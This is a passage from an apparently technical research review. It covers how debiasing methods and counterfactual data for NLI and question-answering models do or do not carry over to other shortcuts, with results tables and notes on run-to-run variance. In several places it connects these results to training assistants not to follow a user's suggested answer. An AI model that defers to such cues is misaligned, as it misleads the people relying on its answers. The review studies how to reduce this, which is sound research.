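Liu and colleagues also measured how closely accuracy on one test set tracks accuracy on another. They used 30 runs of ten model types without debiasing, from older sentence encoders to large pretrained models. HANS accuracy correlated most with accuracy on misleading words and swapped sentences, and only weakly with accuracy on word replacement.

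Overlap debiasing produced the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy on misleading words and swapped sentences but raising it on word replacement. The ten model types differ greatly in overall strength, and stronger models tend to do better on many tests for many reasons. Correlations across these models are therefore weak evidence of which shortcuts a targeted fix will weaken together. Likewise, even if assistants that follow one cue also tend to follow another, training against the first may not weaken the second.

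### Two ends of the same feature

Debiasing can even fail to carry over from one end of a feature's range to the other. HANS covers only pairs with full word overlap. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MultiNLI and measured its accuracy on SNLI pairs across the whole range of overlap.

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy when entailment is right | Accuracy when entailment is wrong |
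|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The model nearly always predicts entailment when the hypothesis fully overlaps with the premise. When they overlap little, it tends to predict non-entailment and so rejects many true entailments, such as "People are outside" for a premise about a couple sitting in the grass.

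Rajaee and colleagues tried three remedies: longer training, extra training on examples that a simple model had failed to retain, and product of experts with a very small BERT as the bias-only model. Product of experts raised accuracy on the misleading half of HANS from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered accuracy on the true entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%. All three remedies barely changed the model's performance on examples with low overlap.

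The product-of-experts model also improved from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a dataset of NLI examples that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers filtered. So debiasing can improve accuracy on other data even when the model still relies on a known shortcut.

### Combining three fixes

Since each fix left other shortcuts in place, Liu and colleagues tried to apply all three together. They compared three ways of doing so.

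| Method | HANS | Surface patterns | Length mismatch | Ordinary MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 63.8 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| Multiply the three example weights | 54.6 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| One product of experts with all three bias-only models | 61.5 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Ensemble of three separately reweighted models | 72.5 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 84.5 |

Multiplying the weights did worse on HANS than reweighting for any one of the shortcuts, possibly because an example keeps most of its weight only if all three bias-only models fail on it. Suppose an example has a weight of 0.9 for overlap, because overlap points to the wrong label, and 0.2 for hypothesis wording, because the wording reveals the right one. The product of all three weights is at most 0.18, so the model learns little from an example that would have taught it to rely less on overlap.

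The ensemble avoids this conflict by training the models separately and combining their predictions at test time. On HANS, it beat its best member, which scored 69.2%, even though another member scored only 56.9%. But Liu and colleagues compared it with a single ordinary BERT, so some of the gain may come from using three models. The result also involves no transfer, because each shortcut still needed its own fix.

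*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) reports similar problems with images and visual question answering, where debiasing methods did not scale to several forms of bias and depended heavily on the data used to tune them.

### Debiasing without naming the shortcut

Starting in 2020, several groups replaced the handmade bias-only model with a general model that is bad at the task, on the theory that such a model relies on shortcuts.

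Utama and colleagues tested this theory by planting a shortcut in MultiNLI. They put a digit before the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs, with 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the version. Early in training, ordinary BERT scored 100% on test items with the right digit and almost 0% on items with a wrong one. This showed that BERT learns an easy shortcut before it learns the task, but the experiment did not test whether debiasing removes the shortcut.

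Their *shallow model* is therefore a copy of BERT trained for three epochs on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples. They chose these settings so that the model would get 60 to 70% of the remaining examples right and would nearly always be highly confident. The shallow model then serves as the bias-only model in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead limited the size of their *weak learner*, a BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model. It was trained on all of MultiNLI and reached 67% accuracy. They used it in a product of experts, and in one version they added the standard loss with a weight of 0.3 to recover some accuracy on ordinary data.

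Debiasing with a weak learner fails if that learner is too capable. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where the correct label is non-entailment, but 3% on the pairs where it is entailment and 28% on MultiNLI. The main model had learned to avoid the answers that a fairly competent model would give.

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in using a three-label model to detect shortcuts. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so low confidence in two labels forces high confidence in the third. A neutral pair with little overlap and no negation could look like a shortcut case only because it lacks the signs of the other two labels.

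They therefore train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, called a *bias expert*. Write q for the probability that an ordinary weak model gives to an example's correct label. The training weights are

- q^α for examples of the expert's own label
- (1 − q)^α for all other examples

Each expert gives more weight to easy examples of its own label and hard examples of other labels. For NLI, α is 0.2, so an own-label example gets a weight of 0.63 if q = 0.1 and 0.98 if q = 0.9. A softmax combines the experts' outputs into one set of label probabilities for a product of experts.

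Jeon and colleagues compared the three approaches on NLI, fact verification and paraphrase detection. PAWS, the challenge set for paraphrase detection, consists of sentence pairs that share many words.

| Method | HANS | Fact-verification challenge set | PAWS | Ordinary MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 62.4 | 63.1 | 33.5 | 84.5 |
| Shallow model, product of experts | 66.8 | 65.8 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
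| Weak learner, product of experts | 67.9 | 65.7 | 46.4 | 83.3 |
| Bias experts | 72.6 | 68.1 | 58.1 | 82.7 |

On HANS, these scores roughly match or exceed those of the named-shortcut methods, which reached 68% to 69% in the same comparison. But progress varied across the HANS rules. On pairs where entailment is the wrong answer, bias experts reached 83.7% for the lexical overlap rule but only 26.4% for the subsequence rule and 45.2% for the constituent rule.

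### How unknown the shortcuts were

The gains on HANS don't count as transfer, because the shallow and weak models had picked up word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training examples that their weak learner got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis containing a negation, and in another 43%, it had predicted entailment for a pair with at least five words in common. They were looking for these two patterns, but they also noticed that the weak learner tended to treat words such as "dull" and "boring" as signs of contradiction.

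Utama and colleagues found the same two shortcuts by splitting the MultiNLI test items according to whether a simple classifier could solve them. When the classifier used overlap features, ten shallow models scored 79 to 85% on the items it solved and 56 to 59% on the rest. When it used only the hypothesis, the models scored 72 to 77% and 48 to 50%.

A recent search with fewer assumptions again found familiar shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns from unlabeled MultiNLI examples and write each as a short program. They kept the patterns that predicted a label on fresh data, then edited each pattern out of sample texts while preserving the meaning and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. The edits confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including forms of word overlap and negation. Debiasing on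 the confirmed patterns raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points.

The method still targeted the shortcut, even though the researchers did not have to name it. This is like training on a varied mixture of cues that includes the test cue, so the gain belongs in the denominator of the transfer ratio.

Sanh and colleagues tested one shortcut besides overlap and negation, a planted label like the one in He and colleagues' experiment. When the label was right in at least 60% of the 20,000 training examples, product of experts did better than ordinary training, although it too failed as the share neared 100%. The method can therefore handle a shortcut other than overlap and negation if the weak learner learns it, but this test does not show that it would help with a shortcut the weak learner misses.

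Even when a weak learner found a shortcut, the main model did not always improve. Sanh and colleagues' weak learner used negation heavily and scored only 46.7% on the hard part of MultiNLI, where a hypothesis-only model fails. Training with product of experts left the main model's accuracy there essentially unchanged, at 76.5% compared with 77.0% without it. Adding the ordinary loss to product of experts raised accuracy to 77.6%.

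Results on other datasets were also mixed. After training on SNLI, product of experts raised accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set of varied linguistic problems and from 81.2% to 78.1% on Hard SNLI. Utama and colleagues had steadier but smaller gains. With confidence regularization, their shallow model improved accuracy on all four other NLI datasets they tried, by 1.1 points on average. Targeting overlap alone improved accuracy by 0.4 points on average but reduced it on two of the four.

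### Several question-answering shortcuts at once

*Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020) combined four bias-only models for question answering. One was given only the question word, such as "when", another only the sentence most similar to the question, and a third only the passage, without the question. The fourth was a small general model. At least one of the four could answer 65% of the examples in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and all four could answer 23%.

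Their method treats an example as suspect only to the extent that every bias-only model solves it:

suspicion = minimum over k of [βₖ × (1 − Aₖ ÷ A)]

Here βₖ is the probability that bias-only model k assigns to the right answer, or 0 if its prediction is wrong. Aₖ is that model's accuracy on the whole dataset, and A is the accuracy of an ordinary model. The factor in parentheses shrinks when a shortcut solves much of the data, so that the method does not discard most of the training signal. In the version below, the suspicion score determines how much to flatten a teacher model's predictions, as in confidence regularization.

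| Training on Natural Questions | Change on the same dataset | Average change on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity only | −5.34 | +0.29 |
| All four shortcuts, averaged in debiased focal loss | +0.66 | +0.36 |
| All four shortcuts, Wu and colleagues' method | +1.29 | +2.36 |

The changes are in percentage points of exactly correct answers. Targeting only the most common shortcut hurt accuracy on Natural Questions and barely raised it on the other datasets. The rest of the evidence for needing to target all four shortcuts is weaker. When Wu and colleagues targeted only the passage-without-question shortcut, accuracy still rose by about 2 points on the other datasets, although it fell by about 1 point on Natural Questions.

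Debiasing may also explain only part of the gain on other datasets. In a version that reweights examples, the gain was 1.7 points, and it disappeared when the model learned from the plain answers instead of the teacher's probabilities.

### Measuring reliance directly

A model can become more accurate on another dataset without relying less on shortcuts, since the same shortcuts may work there too. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) therefore measured reliance on seven SQuAD shortcuts separately, including the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, the number of words that the question and passage share, and the length of the answer.

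For each shortcut, Mikula and colleagues split the SQuAD test questions into two groups, such as answers near a question word and answers far from one. They drew 800 questions from each group 100 times and recorded how often the model's answer was exactly right. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the gap between the low end of the better group's range and the high end of the worse group's range, or zero if the ranges overlapped. Some questions are harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so they used human annotators as a reference point. A model can also shrink the gap by getting worse on the easier group, so they also reported accuracy on the harder group.

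They then debiased BERT against one shortcut at a time with learned-mixin, confidence regularization, and a simple baseline that repeats examples from the rarer group until both groups are the same size. Only the baseline reduced reliance on the targeted shortcut every time. Learned-mixin produced the largest average reduction but often lowered accuracy on SQuAD.

Reliance on shortcuts that a fix did not target rose on average, by 0.31 for confidence regularization, 0.38 for resampling and 0.6 for learned-mixin. These averages cover the cases where each method worked best on its target, and they include a few shortcuts on which reliance fell. One training run per setting is too few to rank the methods. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a possible reason for the increases: removing a weak shortcut can leave a model more dependent on a strong one. Their evidence is from image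 classifiers, which relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks.

Changes in accuracy on other datasets did not track changes in reliance on the targeted shortcut. Averaged over three datasets and all targeted shortcuts, F1 rose by 2.3 points with confidence regularization but fell by 0.5 with resampling and by 5.3 with learned-mixin. The method that reliably reduced reliance on its target shortcut did not raise average F1 on the other datasets. When confidence regularization targeted the distance between answer and question words, F1 on the other datasets rose by 2.8 points, even though reliance on that shortcut increased by 1.1.

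Shortcuts shared across datasets would explain this. Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on other question-answering datasets and found that every shortcut a model learned from SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one of the others. The model trained on TriviaQA relied on all of them more than the SQuAD model did. Only training on AdversarialQA reduced reliance on every shortcut for which reliance had exceeded the human level. Annotators wrote AdversarialQA's questions to try to fool a model trained on SQuAD.

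## Training on counterexamples and counterfactual pairs

Researchers can also discourage a shortcut by changing the training data instead of the loss. They can add counterexamples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or pairs of examples that differ in one respect. In a *label-changing pair*, the difference changes the right answer. For example, a premise about children eating pizza entails "The children are eating something" but contradicts "The children are drinking something". In a *label-preserving pair*, the right answer stays the same, as when Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence to a paragraph.

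Consistency training uses only label-preserving pairs, because adding a cue to a prompt does not change the right answer. Much of the best-known work on debiasing data used label-changing pairs, so not all of its findings apply.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data lacked the right examples, or because it can't learn what the set requires. To tell the two apart, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had already trained on an ordinary dataset and trained them a little more on a small sample of the challenge set. They then tested the models on new items from both sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

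1. The model does well on both sets. The original training data had a gap, and a few examples filled it.
2. Neither score changes much. The model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix.
3. The score on the original set falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two sets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains a shortcut that the other lacks.

They tried this on two NLI models and two question-answering models, all older than BERT, and saw all three outcomes.

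| Challenge set | How it differs from ordinary data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 1 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 1 |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | 2 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs that compare quantities | 3 |
| SQuAD distractors | A misleading sentence after the paragraph | 3 |

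On the word overlap and negation challenge sets, one of the NLI models needed 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the gap between its ordinary and challenge scores.

But a closed gap does not prove that the model has learned the skill. The same model also closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, surely too few to teach arithmetic. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules solve over 80% of that set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral, so the model had probably swapped one shortcut for another. On the SQuAD distractors, 400 examples closed about 60% of the gap for BiDAF but lowered its ordinary score by 7%. It may have learned to ignore the last sentence, as Jia and Liang suspected of their own retrained system.

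The third outcome also appears in other papers. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), further training on altered examples helped a model reason about altered tables but hurt its performance on the original ones. The loss in performance can be modest. In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020), training on a mixture of attacks raised RoBERTa's F1 on varied SQuAD distractors from 45.3 to 79.4 and lowered it on ordinary SQuAD by 2.3 points.

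These experiments trained and tested on the same kinds of challenge data, so they don't measure transfer.

### How varied the examples need to be

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) extended inoculation in *Diversify Your Datasets* by making the training and test examples differ in one controlled way at a time. One kind of inference they studied was the dative alternation, where "They lent Italy some land" entails "They lent some land to Italy" but contradicts "They lent Italy". The other involved numbers, where "more than 4 thousand members" entails "more than 3 thousand members".

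Crowd workers filled the gaps in templates made from 58 MultiNLI premises, and the filled templates were used to generate about 690,000 sentence pairs. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored 51% on the pairs testing datives, because it labelled nearly all of them as entailment, and 40% on the pairs testing numbers.

Ordinary inoculation appeared to fix both problems. With up to 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and MultiNLI accuracy fell by about two points. The numbers took 10,000 examples or more and cost up to 6.5 points on MultiNLI. The controlled tests gave a less uniform picture:

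| Change between training and test | Datives | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| More complex sentences | Clearly worse than training on complex sentences | Little difference after 3,000 examples |
| Different content | New verbs: little difference | New number ranges: below 70% even after 20,000 examples |

In the number test, the model trained on numbers from 30 to 49 and was tested on 60 to 79 and 200 to 299. It did much better on new sentences with numbers from the training range, so Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had memorized which of those numbers are larger than others. Ordinary inoculation would not have revealed this, because its training and test examples covered the same range.

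Variety therefore helped only if it was the right kind, which differed between the two tasks. In the dative training, more verbs would have helped little, while more complex sentences would have helped a lot. Gupta and colleagues' consistency-trained model similarly handled new phrasings of the cue but not a new position.

### From one construction to others

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked whether training on examples of one grammatical construction would improve performance on others. They considered two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT might not represent the relevant grammar, in which case it would need many examples of each construction. Or it might represent the grammar but not use it for NLI because MultiNLI rarely requires it, in which case a few examples of one construction might help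 with many.

Their most successful method took a MultiNLI hypothesis, swapped its subject and object, and labelled the result as not entailed by the original. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to about 297,000 ordinary ones and trained 15 BERT models for each size. These are the average accuracies, in percent, on HANS pairs where entailment is the wrong label:

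| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 1,215 added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap rule* | | |
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 |
| Sentences with prepositional phrases | 41 | 89 |
| Sentences with relative clauses | 33 | 83 |
| Passives | 1 | 13 |
| *Subsequence rule, all constructions* | 5 | 23 |
| *Constituent rule, all constructions* | 13 | 18 |

The error rate fell by 100% on the swapped sentences (from 81% to zero) and by about half on the other overlap pairs (from 70% to 34%). If the swapped sentences count as the trained construction, the transfer ratio is about 0.5 for the other overlap pairs, about 0.2 for the subsequence rule and less than 0.1 for the constituent rule.

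Even these figures overstate the improvement, because the models also became less likely to predict entailment when it was correct. Accuracy on true entailments fell from 96% to 77% for lexical overlap and from 99% to 85% for subsequences. Average accuracy across the two labels rose from 62% to 75% on lexical overlap but only from 52% to 54% on subsequences. The added pairs mostly helped with the rule they contradicted. MultiNLI accuracy remained at 84%.

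Adding more pairs or more kinds of pairs helped little. Accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs was 71% with 405 added pairs and 73% with 1,215. At the larger size, an even mix of swapped sentences and passives reached 71%, while passives alone reached only 31%, about the same as no added pairs. Even on the passive items in HANS, training on swapped sentences worked better than training on passives (13% versus 1%). Training on randomly shuffled words with a random label did not help either.

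Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented some of the grammar and needed only a little more training to use it, but that it may not have represented passives well enough. They contrast this with an earlier result from McCoy and colleagues, who found that training on HANS itself helped on another overlap test only when the test sentences were about as long as those in HANS.

### Counterfactually augmented data

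Swapping subject and object requires someone to have identified the shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hoped to avoid this requirement by asking crowd workers to edit text so that the correct label changed, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The workers reversed the opinion in movie reviews and edited SNLI premises or hypotheses to fit a different label. For a premise about a lecture hall, one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field".

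For NLI, workers edited the premise and, separately, the hypothesis of each original pair to fit each of the other two labels. This turned about 1,700 originals into 8,300 examples. The edited premises undermine the hypothesis shortcut because each original hypothesis appears once with each label. A model given only hypotheses scored 60% on ordinary SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, but 44% after training on the augmented set. Guessing the most common label scores 35%.

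BERT, which saw both sentences, also changed:

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary examples | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 augmented examples | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary examples | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The 20-point gain on edited premises is large, but workers wrote those test items under the same instructions as the training edits. Kaushik and colleagues also tested sentiment models on other data. BERT trained on half original and half edited reviews beat BERT trained on the same total number of reviews, all original, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.

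The corresponding test for NLI found no advantage for counterfactual augmentation over ordinary data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 augmented examples, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They ran 20 trials for each training set and drew five different samples of the ordinary data. On MultiNLI, the augmented set beat the 1,700 originals but did no better than the ordinary set of the same size.

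On most of the diagnostic tests, models trained on the augmented and ordinary sets also performed about equally. On MultiNLI items with "and false is not true" after the hypothesis, training on the augmented set gave worse results than both alternatives, even though the set contained all 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also point to the augmented set's lower variety, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

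### Why the edits did not help more

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the failure with a simple linear model. If an editor changes one feature of an entailment example to make its label contradiction, all the other features stay the same, so they no longer predict the label across the pair. A linear model trained on many such pairs gives these unchanged features a weight of zero.

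Training on counterfactual pairs teaches a model to ignore features that the editors leave unchanged. This helps with shortcuts, even those nobody has noticed, but it also makes the model ignore valid evidence that wasn't edited. If the editors always change "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to compare verbs and neglects numbers. It may then miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children". Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too little of the valid evidence, a model trained with the edits can do worse than one trained without them.

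To test this, they sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. For comparison, they trained a model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. Each accuracy is the average of five runs.

| Training edits | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
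|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words cut errors on that type of edit by 18% but increased errors on the other five types by an average of 18%. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, perhaps because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes many smaller edits.

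Results were better in question answering. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on replaced words raised accuracy on all four other edit types, by about 10 points or more on three of them. Training on changed negations raised accuracy by 10 points on negation and 8 points on inserted words, but lowered it slightly on replaced words and phrases. So training on one kind of edit can improve accuracy on others, but which kinds do this depends on the task.

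Variety had a clearer effect in Joshi and He's experiments. With the NLI training set held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added more types of edit. Adding more of the existing crowdsourced edits helped less. The augmented data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. With the full augmented set, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 73.8% when trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

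The editors also repeated the habits that had created the original shortcuts. Contradictions were even more common among examples with a negation word in the hypothesis in the augmented set than in the originals. Accuracy on MultiNLI items where negation points to the wrong label fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The link between word overlap and entailment also strengthened.

One possible remedy is to allow larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data for sentiment classifiers than people's minimal edits.

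### Generated and filtered datasets

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tried to build a whole dataset with fewer shortcuts instead of using pairs. They trained GPT-2 to write NLI examples, used a strong NLI model to discard those with doubtful labels, and then filtered out examples that strengthened a known shortcut.

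The filter measures how far a feature's labels depart from an even split. If a feature occurs in n examples and a share p of them has a given label, then

z = (p − 1/3) ÷ √((1/3 × 2/3) ÷ n)

For example, if "nobody" occurs in 900 hypotheses and 400 of them are contradictions, z is about 7, far more than chance would produce. The features include single words, word pairs, sentence length, word overlap and a hypothesis-only model's predictions. The program builds the dataset in batches and recalculates z before each one, rejecting new examples that contain the features with the most extreme z so far. This addresses the worry that removing one shortcut creates another, at least for features on the list.

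At first the filter rejected about 85% of the examples generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the shortcuts too. So Wu, Gardner and colleagues trained GPT-2 further to avoid the kinds of text the filter rejected.

The table shows accuracy for BERT. "Hard MultiNLI" contains the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

| Training | HANS | Hard MultiNLI | Ordinary MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
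| Original data | 54.4 | 75.9 | 84.1 |
| Original plus filtered new data | 62.6 | 78.6 | 85.1 |
| Filtered original plus filtered new data | 67.7 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| Product of experts, original data | 63.4 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
| Product of experts, original plus filtered new data | 68.8 | 80.0 | 85.4 |

The 13-point gain on HANS from data alone is partly due to a low starting point. The final score of 67.7% is close to what product of experts and reweighting reached in other studies. Combining the new data with product of experts scored about five points higher on HANS than product of experts alone, but each of those scores comes from a single run, and the standard deviation in the five-run experiments was as high as 5.9 points.

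The new data also improved results on most of the tests that had exposed the weaknesses of single-shortcut debiasing. With both parts filtered, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.8% on surface patterns and from 64.8% to 71.1% on misleading words. A fix can therefore reduce several shortcuts at once without increasing reliance on another, but these gains are not evidence of transfer to unlisted shortcuts, because the filter's list already covered hypothesis wording and overlap.

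### When the answer should stay the same

In a label-preserving pair, the edited feature varies while the answer stays fixed, so the model learns to ignore that feature, which is the reverse of what a label-changing pair teaches. The rest of the example remains useful as evidence. Joshi and He's explanation for neglected evidence therefore doesn't apply to consistency training, because training a model to ignore "I think the answer is B" doesn't teach it to neglect parts of the question. But consistency training also lacks the main advantage of label-changing pairs, which is that they can weaken shortcuts nobody has noticed. If the training pairs vary only a user's guess, they don't directly train the model to ignore a black square. Any transfer depends on how the model connects the two cues.

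The closest precedent in form is a method for toxicity classifiers. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They added a penalty for scoring a comment x and its altered version x′ differently:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

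Here g is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Like the consistency target for an assistant, the penalty needs no label. Garg and colleagues report that the penalty made predictions more alike across identity terms without harming accuracy. They trained on 35 terms and tested on 12 others, but in this report's scheme new identity terms are closer to new wordings than to a new cue type.

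They also warn that some pairs should not receive equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". One of their variants therefore applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such pairs.

Training on label-preserving pairs can also make a model too insensitive. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT on MultiNLI with random synonym substitutions meant to preserve the label. They then searched for synonyms that changed the model's prediction and for an antonym that should have changed it but didn't. The synonym attack's success rate fell from 37% to 11%, but the antonym attack's rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 67%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

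Their remedy uses both kinds of pairs:

loss = ordinary loss + α × d(x, s) + β × max(0, m − d(x, c))

In this formula, s is a version of x with synonyms, c is a version with an antonym, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two examples. The second term pulls x and s together. The third pushes x and c apart until the distance between them is at least m. α and β set the weights. A closely related version of this loss lowered the antonym attack's success rate to 34% and the synonym attack's to 26%. The model became more robust to both attacks but lost over half of the improvement on synonyms.

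For an assistant, a label-changing pair could start from the question about −8 × (−4). The answer should stay at 32 if the user adds "I think the answer is B", but change to −32 if the user adds "Sorry, the first number should be 8". Consistency training on only the first kind of pair does not teach the model to distinguish the two additions.

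## Repeat runs, natural data and larger models

Most of the gains on challenge sets came from a handful of BERT training runs, and some researchers chose their settings by looking at the test scores. Other researchers have since repeated the training many times, criticized this way of choosing settings, tested robustness methods on data from other sources, and measured how well a better model does without debiasing.

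### One hundred runs of BERT

A random number called the *seed* sets some of a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained model. Only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the examples differed between runs.

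| Accuracy (%) | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| *HANS pairs where entailment is wrong* | | | |
| Lexical overlap rule | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subsequence rule | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent rule | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs that only swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. On ordinary MultiNLI items, two runs gave the same label 93% of the time on average, so a researcher could not have detected the difference from the ordinary scores.

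The misleading lexical overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point range between runs on those pairs moves the total HANS score by about 8 points. That is more than the 6.8 points that example reweighting gained in Clark and colleagues' comparison. Anyone who trains each model only once could find or miss a gain of that size by chance.

Averages over several runs are more trustworthy than single runs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained each model four times. The standard deviation on HANS was 1.9 points for ordinary BERT and 0.2 for debiased focal loss. Debiased focal loss gained 7.4 points over ordinary BERT, more than seven times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages. Product of experts gained 4.4 points, over four times its standard error, so both methods' gains on the targeted shortcut are real.

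The effects on other shortcuts are much harder to tell from noise. In the same experiments, debiasing against overlap raised accuracy on hard MultiNLI, which targets hypothesis wording, from 77.6% to 77.9% with product of experts and to 77.7% with debiased focal loss, for transfer ratios of about 0.13 and 0.03. Debiasing against hypothesis wording lowered HANS accuracy by 1.5 and 1.2 points, less than one standard deviation of ordinary BERT's score. Liu and colleagues' negative ratios came from medians of three runs, so it is safer to read them as little or no transfer than as harm. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues targeted both shortcuts together with product of experts, the model scored 78.6% on hard MultiNLI and 68.0% on HANS, so one model could have both fixes.

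### Why challenge sets are noisy

HANS scores are unstable across training runs, even though the dataset has 30,000 items. To find out why, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models ten times each for *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. BERT's standard deviation was 0.2 points on MultiNLI, 1.5 on HANS and 3.8 on a numerical reasoning test.

Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels item i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a test with N items,

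variance of accuracy = (1 ÷ N²) × Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2 ÷ N²) × Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term covers answers that change independently from run to run, and it shrinks as the test grows. The second covers answers that change together, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't reduce it. For BERT on HANS, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.10 points, so nearly all the noise comes from the second. When a new run changes the answer to one HANS sentence, it tends to change the answers to others from the same template. As a result, HANS scores vary between runs about as much as scores on a test with 130 unrelated items.

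Scores on Hard SNLI, whose items crowd workers wrote individually, varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Scores on a test that puts the same cue in front of thousands of questions would probably vary between training runs as HANS scores do. Adding more kinds of cue would reduce this variation more than adding questions, which would have little effect.

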